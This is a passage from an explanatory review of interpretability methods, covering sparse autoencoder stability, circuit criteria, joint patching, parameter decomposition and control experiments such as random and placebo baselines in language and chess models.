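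For recovering a network's features, an SAE's limit on active entries can matter more than its reconstruction accuracy. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions, with only one or two present in a typical input. The SAEs recovered 11% of the features with 13 active entries and all of them with 4, even though their reconstruction error was about 34 times as large with 4.

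An SAE entry can match a feature's direction and still never fire when that feature is present. Bal found this for 17 of 22 matched entries in a badly trained SAE, and for 2 of 22 even in a well-trained one.

### Do different SAEs find the same parts?

When the true features are unknown, researchers can at least compare dictionaries with each other. If an SAE finds the parts a network uses, a larger SAE should find the same parts, perhaps with some additions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 dictionary entries.

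Their first method, *stitching*, inserts entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the researcher has to replace its most similar entries with the new one. Both cases were common. The SAE with 1,536 entries had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other entries closely resembled several entries in the smaller SAE, as if training had merged them.

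A sparsity penalty should encourage merging. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine entries, one for each combination, it can describe the blue square with a single entry. The larger dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, even if the network handles colour and shape independently. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because the larger dictionary has more entries than there are true parts and some sets of parts, such as "blue" and "red", never occur together.

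Leask and colleagues looked for merged entries in a real model by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 original directions. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

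The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original entries are not simply sums of these parts. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its entries are no more certain to be basic than the ones it divides. The results are stronger evidence against a unique list than for any particular replacement. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether such a list exists and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

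Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order. They then matched the entries of one SAE to those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of entries were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B.

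More runs helped only slightly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's entries still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unmatched entries had clear meanings. One was for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its partner in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients, agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs had found over 90% of entries shared between seeds in GPT-2. This counts against using agreement as a test of truth, because TopK SAEs recovered known features much better than the other designs did.

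Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic account of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average entry reappeared in about three quarters of the others, by a looser standard that compares only decoder directions. Removing unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for how rarely those fired.

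The unstable entries also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs seem to learn the same subspace but divide it along different axes, which is the ambiguity that sparsity was supposed to remove. Stable entries are better candidates for real features, but stability doesn't prove that they are real, because a training objective that rewards a merged entry such as "blue square" may produce it with every seed.

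### How do SAEs compare with dictionaries built from labels?

Makelov and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries on the indirect-object task. They labelled each sentence with its indirect object, its repeated name and the order of the two, then computed the supervised dictionaries' directions from these labels. The supervised dictionaries reproduced the activations that matter for the task and let the researchers change one attribute with small edits.

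The editing test is designed not to penalise SAEs for using different concepts from the researchers. For each sentence, a search chooses which active entries to remove and add to bring the activation as close as possible to the target, regardless of what the entries mean. SAEs trained on indirect-object sentences needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general text. Both kinds of SAE contained entries that the researchers could interpret, but both gave less control than the supervised dictionaries.

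Makelov and colleagues found two problems in the SAEs trained on the task. When an activation carried two relevant attributes, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight (*feature occlusion*). They also split attributes with only two values into many entries with no clear meaning (*over-splitting*). Both problems also appeared in toy models, so they probably aren't specific to GPT-2.

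The comparison shows that a dictionary giving better control over the network existed for these activations, and that training for sparsity and reconstruction didn't produce it. But the supervised dictionaries had a large advantage, because Makelov and colleagues chose the labels with a published account of the circuit in mind. The comparison doesn't show that anyone could find such a dictionary for an unfamiliar task.

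### Features of the data or features of the model?

Even perfect recovery might not identify the parts a network uses, because the uniqueness theorem concerns the parts that generate the data, and the network may compute with something else. Critics of SAEs distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in the activations, from *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations.

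One of their examples is a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw an animal from those numbers. Every drawing uses all fifty, so the activations that encode them aren't sparse. An SAE trained on these activations could describe each one much more sparsely, with entries such as "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe".

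But the drawing layers don't use the category "giraffe". They depend only on properties such as the length of the tail and the furriness of the coat. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if it had never seen a unicorn in training. The SAE's entries would still pass a patching test, because replacing "giraffe" with "elephant" changes all fifty numbers at once and the network draws an elephant.

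The three-unit network from earlier has a similar problem. A single entry along the diagonal that PCA found can describe any of its states, while a description using the separate units needs two active parts. Sparsity therefore favours the diagonal too, although the output doesn't use unit 1. Critics give another example, in which a layer of ten hidden units computes $x^2$ and the next layer uses only one direction in it. That direction doesn't stand out in the activations, so a researcher has to look at the next layer to find it.

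Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model does many different tasks, while the drawing network does one thing for every input. A language model may use knowledge of Latin grammar, computer code and animal anatomy, but rarely all of them for the same word. Even if it uses a dense set of variables for each task, those variables are inactive most of the time because each task is rare. An SAE's dictionary also has to cover all these tasks. It may not have room for 1,000 separate animals, in which case fifty entries that fire together would be a better use of space.

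A related reply is that a small dictionary favors reusable parts. Suppose activations cluster around five points, $w$, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $y + z$, and a dictionary has room for only two entries. It does best to learn $y$ and $z$, because it can then also represent $y + z$ as their sum. A larger dictionary favors merged entries instead, as in the blue square example. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether real dictionaries are small compared with the number of things a language model represents. The meta-SAE results suggest that, for at least some concepts in GPT-2, a dictionary with 49,152 entries is already large enough for merging.

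Defenders also point out that training favours concepts built around patterns in the data, since those patterns help the network predict text. If SAE entries reflected only the data, they should be just as interpretable in a network with random weights. In an early test on Pythia-70M, they were less interpretable in the randomised network, where the best entries fired on single words and most entries had no visible pattern. However, Gerasimov and colleagues cite later work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks still received plausible automatic explanations, so this reply is weaker than it first appeared.

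The critics propose using more information about what the network does with its activations. The end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* are a step in this direction. They wouldn't necessarily help with the giraffe example, because a single entry that restores all fifty numbers also restores the drawing, and using it is still sparser than using fifty separate entries. Partly for this reason, some researchers have begun to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

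## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality add?

Methods that decompose weights share several goals with earlier work on *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task and judged it by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Each criterion rules out a kind of rival account that a single successful patch does not, but very different accounts of the same network can still meet all three.

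### Three scores for a circuit

To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues *knocked out* the heads outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice.

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $C$ run normally. Let $M$ be the whole network, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit $C$ with the components in $K$ also knocked out.

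| Criterion | Requirement | Rival it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | A circuit that can't do the task alone |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K$ within $C$ | A circuit that leaves out a backup |
| Minimality | For every component $v$ in $C$, some $K$ without $v$ makes $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ large | A circuit padded with idle components |

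Suppose a network $M$ contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either of them works. Let $F$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, because $F(C_1) = F(M) = 1$. But it is incomplete, because if we knock out all of $C_1$, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the full network still scores 1 using $C_2$.

The two sub-circuits together are complete, but they are minimal only because the formula allows a choice of $K$. Removing one component of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ works, but it breaks the behaviour once $K$ includes all of $C_2$.

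In GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, keeping 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference for some choice of $K$. The completeness results were worse. The circuit and the network stayed close when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or knocked out a whole class of heads, but a search for bad cases found choices of $K$ that separated them by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Testing every set is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

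Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads from both the network and the small circuit exposed the omission, because the network then did much better. In the full network, removing all the heads that normally copy the name lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads take over.

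$F$ is also an average, so a circuit that is overconfident on half the sentences and underconfident on the rest can look perfectly faithful. Minimality often gets less attention than faithfulness and completeness. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest one.

### Do the criteria exclude arbitrary directions?

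The same formulas apply to a decomposition if we knock out directions instead of heads. A full random basis is perfectly faithful, because its directions add up to the activation, and perfectly complete, because it leaves nothing out, so minimality is the only one of the three criteria that can count against it.

In a 768-dimensional space, minimality usually rules out random directions. With a linear output, a typical random direction accounts for well under 1% of the whole-state effect, so most would fall below the smallest effect that Wang and colleagues accepted for a head. But they fail because there are so many of them, and arbitrary directions can pass when there are few. In the three-unit network, the random directions $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ each contribute about a third of the effect, so all three count as necessary. The complete set of the network's own units fails because units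 1 and 2 contribute nothing.

If we drop those idle units, unit 3 alone meets all three criteria. So does the diagonal $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ that PCA finds. Keeping only the diagonal reproduces the output, removing it eliminates the effect, and the activations never vary in directions orthogonal to it. We can use the criteria to remove unnecessary parts from a given list, but here they don't determine which list to start from.

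All three scores depend only on the network's output, so they measure *behavioural* faithfulness. An account is *mechanistically* faithful if it also matches how the network produces that output. Completeness partly tests this, because an account with the wrong mechanism will often respond differently from the network when researchers damage both. An account can still be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, and researchers can demonstrate this in a network small enough to search exhaustively.

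### How many explanations fit one small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that made no errors.

For each of these circuits, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each could be implemented. They found 159 placements with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

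One circuit can have conflicting labels. Suppose a network has two hidden units, $n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $n_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$, and answers "true" when $3n_1 - 2n_2$ is above 0.5.

| True inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $3n_1 - 2n_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

$n_1$ computes OR if we count any activation above zero as "true", and AND if we count only its highest activation. We have the same choice for $n_2$. XOR is "OR but not AND", so we can say that $n_1$ computes OR and $n_2$ computes AND, or the reverse, and both descriptions fit every input.

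An intervention can distinguish these two descriptions. If the base has one true input and we replace $n_1$ with its value from a source with no true inputs, the result is $3 \cdot 0 - 2 \cdot 1 = -2$, which is "false". The first description predicts this, but the second predicts "true". Interventions would therefore probably eliminate some of the 45,543 labellings, which only had to fit ordinary activations. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they had already passed an intervention test.

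Similarly, some of the 85 circuits may be smaller circuits with a spare neuron attached, because Méloux and colleagues required only perfect accuracy. Minimality would exclude these. But they report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one, and they question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because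 it left less spare capacity.

Most of these networks are tiny, and a language model may allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search its earlier layers. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

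### Different circuits for the same copying task

The evidence from language models supports a milder conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four, with three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions.

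They used an automated method called ACDC. It starts with all the connections between a model's components and replaces the value one connection carries with the value from a prompt without the repetition. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection. It then tests the next one.

The resulting circuits passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and in all five models, every circuit beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. When the researchers removed a circuit and ran the rest of the model, it got at most one of 225 answers right.

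Yet the circuits had little in common. In the largest model, on average, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two.

The functional tests suggest otherwise. Circuits kept 99–102% of their accuracy on prompts drawn for another circuit from the same band. Adding a band's unique connections to a core shared by all five conditions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on that band. In the largest model, the core alone had 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, but including every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. The same held for the other models above 70 million parameters.

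ACDC's procedure helps explain the variation. If either of two connections is enough to produce the behavior, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences between prompts may decide which one stays. The final circuit looks faithful and has no obviously unnecessary connections, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the substitute.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. Direct knockouts confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task.

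However, the circuits are not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

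The study also shows how much a faithfulness score depends on which connections researchers keep. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a component if any of them belongs to the circuit. Evaluating the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected. A high score may therefore depend partly on connections outside the proposed circuit.

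### What patching one site at a time can miss

Methods that test components one by one have trouble with components that work together, such as backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the opposite case, in which a later component needs both A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run then has no effect, even though A matters.

In Kadu and colleagues' two-site example, A feeds B through a linear connection, so we can work out exactly which pairs of activations are missed by patching one site at a time. Patching A alone reaches only pairs on the line $b = ma + c$, and patching B alone reaches only pairs on the line $a = a_0$, where $a_0$ is A's normal activation.

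Suppose two theories predict the output as different polynomials in $a$ and $b$, and let $D(a, b)$ be the difference between them. The theories agree on all single-site data if $D$ is zero on both lines. A polynomial that is zero wherever $a = a_0$ must contain the factor $a - a_0$, and one that is zero wherever $b = ma + c$ must contain the factor $b - ma - c$. Therefore

$$D(a, b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)\,q(a, b)$$

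for some polynomial $q$.

For example, let $a_0 = 1$ and $b = 2a$, so that $b_0 = 2$. Under one theory, the output is $a + b$, and under its rival, it is $a + b + (a - 1)(b - 2a)$. Patching A to 3 makes $b$ equal to 6, and both theories predict 9. Patching B to 5 leaves $a$ at 1, and both predict 6. But if we patch A to 3 and B to 5 together, the first theory predicts 8 and the second predicts 6.

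The same formula gives the share of dimensions in a space of candidate theories that single-site patching misses. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. If $D$ is at most cubic, $q$ is at most linear, with the form $q_0 + q_1 a + q_2 b$, so single-site patching misses 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30.0%. With $k$ sites, a cubic has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ coefficients, and patching along $k$ straight lines through the normal state fixes only $1 + 3k$ of the dimensions. For five sites, that is 16 out of 56, so single-site patching misses 71.4%. These percentages are shares of dimensions, not estimates of how often a published circuit is wrong.

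They also apply only to linear connections. The hidden terms start at degree five for the simplified normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analysed, and no polynomial term stays hidden for simplified softmax connections. In real language models, no cubic term was completely invisible, although some were much harder to detect without joint patches.

### The four-point contrast

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when a patch sets A to $u$ and B to $v$, with 0 standing for a component's normal output. The *four-point contrast* is

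$$T(u, v) = \bigl[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\bigr].$$

The first bracket gives B's effect when A has changed, and the second gives B's effect when A is normal. If the two components' effects add up, $T$ is zero. In the numerical example, the first theory gives $(8 - 5) - (6 - 3) = 0$, and the second gives $(6 + 3) - (6 - 3) = 6$. Ordinary single-site patching provides only the second bracket. The first requires two measurements, one with both components patched together and one with A changed while B is held at its normal output.

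This test found only a small interaction in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. For A, the researchers used four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and for B, three heads that copy the right name to the output. After excluding runs in which the output barely varied, they had 31 combinations of heads and prompts, each with 256 joint patches. In the median run, the contrast's typical size (its root mean square) was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the copying head's typical effect. The largest departure for any single patch in a run had a median of 17.4% across runs.

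A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. One criterion allowed a contrast of up to 1% of the full range of the copying head's effect, which is looser than it sounds because this range was a median of 6.47 times the typical effect in the first experiment.

The comparison with control heads is unresolved. In the control runs, heads from the first four layers with no known role in the task replaced the steering heads. Only 111 of 268 control runs produced a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise, compared with 281 of 281 runs with the circuit's own heads. Kadu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the circuit's heads interact more than the controls do, and treat the whole result as exploratory.

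The contrast also measures only part of the interaction between these heads. Each patch fixes the copying head's output, so the experiment tests how later computations combine the two heads' outputs. The steering heads are supposed to work by changing what the copying heads attend to, which cannot affect an output that is fixed. The small contrast is therefore consistent with a strong link between the heads.

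A cubic model fitted to single-site data could not replace the joint patches. Its median error in predicting the contrasts was 7.45 logits, whereas always predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. Completeness tests include joint changes, because $K$ can contain several components, but each component is either left at its normal value or set to its average. The tests can therefore miss interactions that appear only at other values.

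### Applying the criteria to weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights, which stay the same for every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i$. Training encourages the components to add up to the original weights, each input to need only a few of them, and each component to be simple. The first property is also called faithfulness, but here the term refers to matching the network's weights, not its behaviour.

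APD estimates which components matter most for an input, then runs the network again with only those. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same goals with a different method. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this method uses smaller pieces and learns to predict each piece's importance instead of keeping a fixed number of them. Each piece is a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, which responds to one direction $v$ in its input and writes to one direction $u$ in its output.

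A decomposition of a network's weights can be faithful, complete and minimal yet reveal nothing about how the network works. For every training input, someone could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output and call it important for that input alone. One leftover component could then make all the components sum to the original weights. The result would be a lookup table that reproduces the network's behaviour on each training input with a single component.

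Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this example to motivate a stricter test. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), predicts an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. It then replaces a weight matrix with

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad g_i \le m_i \le 1,$$

and requires the output to stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of the $m_i$. Pieces with an importance of 1 stay in full, while those with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. The lookup table fails because components meant for other inputs interfere whenever they are partly present. VPD can't try every choice, so it trains on random ones and on ones that gradient ascent selects to do the most damage.

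Bushnaq and colleagues make mechanistic faithfulness measurable in this way. In the three-unit network, their test rules out an account that would pass a simple knockout test. The two diagonals in the plane of units 1 and 2 have effects of 4 and −4, so knocking out both leaves the output unchanged and makes both look unimportant. Knocking out either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

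### What has parameter decomposition found?

Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that overlapped or spanned several dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were used and an average of 205 were active at each token.

Many pieces had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to "and", "or" and "but". A pair of pieces in the second layer made several attention heads attend to recent words. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing other pieces from the same matrix had little effect. An analysis that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism across several heads.

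The researchers also edited a piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They had also picked a task that suited their method.

The decomposition is only partly faithful to the model's behaviour. The table shows the cross-entropy when different pieces run, and the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached that cross-entropy.

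| Pieces running | Cross-entropy | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random amounts of the less important pieces | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The decomposition is also vulnerable to deliberate attack. After 20 steps of searching for damaging values of the $m_i$, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. The model can therefore depend heavily on combinations of pieces that VPD labels unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should withstand every attack, because an adversary can add up tiny contributions from many unimportant pieces. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

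### Are the pieces unique?

VPD avoids one problem that affects sparse dictionaries, which often merge or split features when given more entries. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens. In sparse models trained to imitate the feed-forward blocks, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't produce narrower pieces just because more are available, but it could still divide the weights in different ways while using a similar number of pieces.

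The three-unit network shows that the goals themselves can allow several answers. Its input weights, $(1, 0, 1)$, turn the number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$. For any number $t$, we can write them as

$$(1, 0, 1) = (t, 0, 1) + (1 - t, 0, 0).$$

The output does not depend on unit 1, so we can remove any amount of the second piece without changing the result. Every version therefore adds up to the original weights, needs one rank-one piece for each non-zero input and passes the stricter test. At $t = 0$ the necessary piece writes only to unit 3, and at $t = 1$ it writes along the diagonal that PCA finds.

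In larger networks, the answer also depends on how researchers define simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 separate circuits could merge into eight rank-one pieces, because the circuits in each group are never active at the same time. They added a penalty on pieces that are active too often, to make VPD more likely to separate such circuits. A rival method, local loss landscape decomposition, finds directions in the weights by reconstructing gradients instead of weights, so it may divide the same network differently. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

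## Which checks add evidence beyond a successful patch?

Researchers can rule out particular rival explanations for a successful patch even if they can't rule out all of them. Each of the usual checks tests one kind of rival, such as "any edit of this size would have changed the output" or "the method would have found this in any network". A check adds more evidence when the rival it rules out was more plausible to begin with.

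### Random edits of the same size

An edit can change a network's output just by disturbing it. To test for this, researchers add a random direction of the same length and see whether the output changes as much. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control on directions that determine which language a model writes in. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav ran PCA on activations from 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, kept 150 components, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Adding a large multiple of this component at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the model's output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. Steering the opposite way along the component cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while the random direction left it at 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without any edit.

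This convincingly rules out general disturbance, but random directions are easy to beat. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the chosen component. The random control for Srivastav's edit of strength 5 moved the activation along that component only about as far as an edit of strength 0.11 would. Almost any direction related to language should do better. Srivastav also selected the principal component using language labels, so its advantage over random directions is no evidence that PCA has found the model's own parts.

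For SAEs, a harder control is a randomly chosen entry that is active on the same inputs. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to test entries that predict when two Gemma 3 models will get multiple-choice questions wrong. Many such entries track the question's format, so the researchers first removed those that depended too strongly on the answer letter, prompt template, option order or topic. They then chose 55 entries, edited them one at a time, and measured the change in the answer margin, which is the score of the right letter minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

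Editing the selected entries across the question or the options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, while editing random entries moved it by 0.146. The difference of 0.041 has a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.067, so it is probably real, but random entries produced 78% as large an effect. Adjusting for the size of the edits and other differences between the groups reduced the difference to 0.021, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.048. It remained clear only for edits to the options. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, random entries moved the margin more than the selected ones did (0.237 compared with 0.154).

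These averages don't show the direction of the change. The selected entries raised the margin about as much as they lowered it, and in 41,280 edits to questions and options they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. They still corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random entries did (0.19% compared with 0.06%), although the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of entry and prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the entries influence the model's preference between answers but are not a mechanism for its errors.

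Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method for finding entries linked to hallucinations. Editing the entries it found moved the margin at the final token by 1.76, more than seven times as much as editing random entries, but did not correct detectably more answers. More than 95% of the entries the method relied on had failed the check for format and topic. They were also active far more often, on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the random entries. A comparison with random entries can therefore make an entry that tracks formatting look impressive, unless the controls match it in how often it is active and how large the edit is. The researchers matched their own controls only roughly on both.

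### A pinned piece or just a line to the king?

Random controls can't rule out that a related concept would have had the same effect. A *placebo direction* tests for this by representing a specific alternative concept. The 2026 study *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* looked for absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter chess network that chooses moves without searching ahead. A piece is absolutely pinned if moving it would expose its own king to attack by a bishop, rook or queen.

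In the first tests, a linear probe detected pins much better from the network's activations than from the plain encoding of the board or from an untrained network's activations. It also beat a probe trained on random labels. Patching along the average difference between activations with and without a pin then changed the network's evaluation of the position.

The placebo represented a broader concept, in which a king is geometrically aligned with a bishop, rook or queen, whether or not there is a pin. Patching along this direction had a larger effect than patching by the same amount along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo can't have worked by including much of the pin direction. The network could still use both concepts, with alignment mattering more to the evaluation. But a change in the evaluation after patching along the pin direction is not specific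 evidence for pins if patching along a different concept's direction changes it more.

The second control tested whether a patch changed the network's choice of move. The network places the value of each possible move in one of many buckets, and the main measure counted how often a patch changed the bucket. Suppose the network rates three moves at 62%, 58% and 51%, and a patch lowers each by five points. All three could change bucket, but the first move would still be rated highest. In the study, the recommended move rarely changed, even though the buckets changed much more often.

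The probe also worked best at a different layer from the one where patching had the largest effect, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. Testing a more specific prediction would help. A pinned piece usually can't move legally, so patching in a pin should lower the ratings of that piece's moves in particular, which a general change in the evaluation would not explain.

### The same method on an untrained network

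A method might produce an impressive result regardless of what the network has learned. To test this, researchers apply it to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Adebayo and colleagues popularised this check in 2018 with a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. Some methods produced much the same map after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the map could not have shown what the classifier had learned.

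Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the equivalent for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, some trained and some with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed both kinds of model about equally well. Automatic explanations of the entries also scored about the same, although the random models had learned nothing about language. (Frozen dictionaries randomise the SAE instead.)

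One likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words. An SAE can find an entry that fires on "river", and a language model can describe it accurately, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers. Such an entry may be real in both the random and trained networks, but the scores don't distinguish it from a concept learned in training, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the entries are as well as running random baselines. Their result concerns descriptions and reconstruction, so it doesn't show that patches would work equally well in the two networks. Other experiments have shown that they do for some methods, such as the flexible alignment maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted to untrained language models.

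*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a hypothesis test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for their number. Suppose a researcher applies the same method to a trained network and to 19 networks with random weights. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest.

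The paper rightly calls this a low bar. If an account scores higher on the trained network than on any of the random networks, the result depends on something the network learned. But two incompatible accounts can both pass this test, so passing it doesn't show which one is right.

### Predictions that the account was not fitted to

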